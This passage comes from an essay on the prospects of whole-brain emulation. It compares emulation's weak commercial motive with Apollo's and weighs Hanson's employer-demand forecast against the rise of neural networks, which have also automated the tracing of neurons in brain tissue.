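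The motive is also weaker. Apollo had one customer, a rival to beat and a deadline. Emulation has no such race, and it is hard to sell to people who want to survive death, because they have to hand over their brains before they can find out whether it works. Its advantage over Apollo is that the intermediate steps are useful. A map of a mouse's brain would help research on disease even if no one ever emulated a person, and a programme that pays its way in stages doesn't depend on a president's continued support. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project of this type, which will collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain. Its feasibility and usefulness remain in doubt. Such a model could be valuable to medicine without containing any particular person's memories.

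Hanson expected demand to come from employers, who would run thousands of copies of their best workers. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that training neural networks would probably be a cheaper way to get the same skills than scanning a brain, and so would come first. So far the commenter has been right, and companies have much less reason to pay for emulated programmers than they seemed to have in 2016. But neural networks are also used to trace neurons through brain tissue, and they have removed most of the human labour from that job. Artificial intelligence may therefore make emulation cheap enough to attempt, though after removing the main commercial reason to do it.
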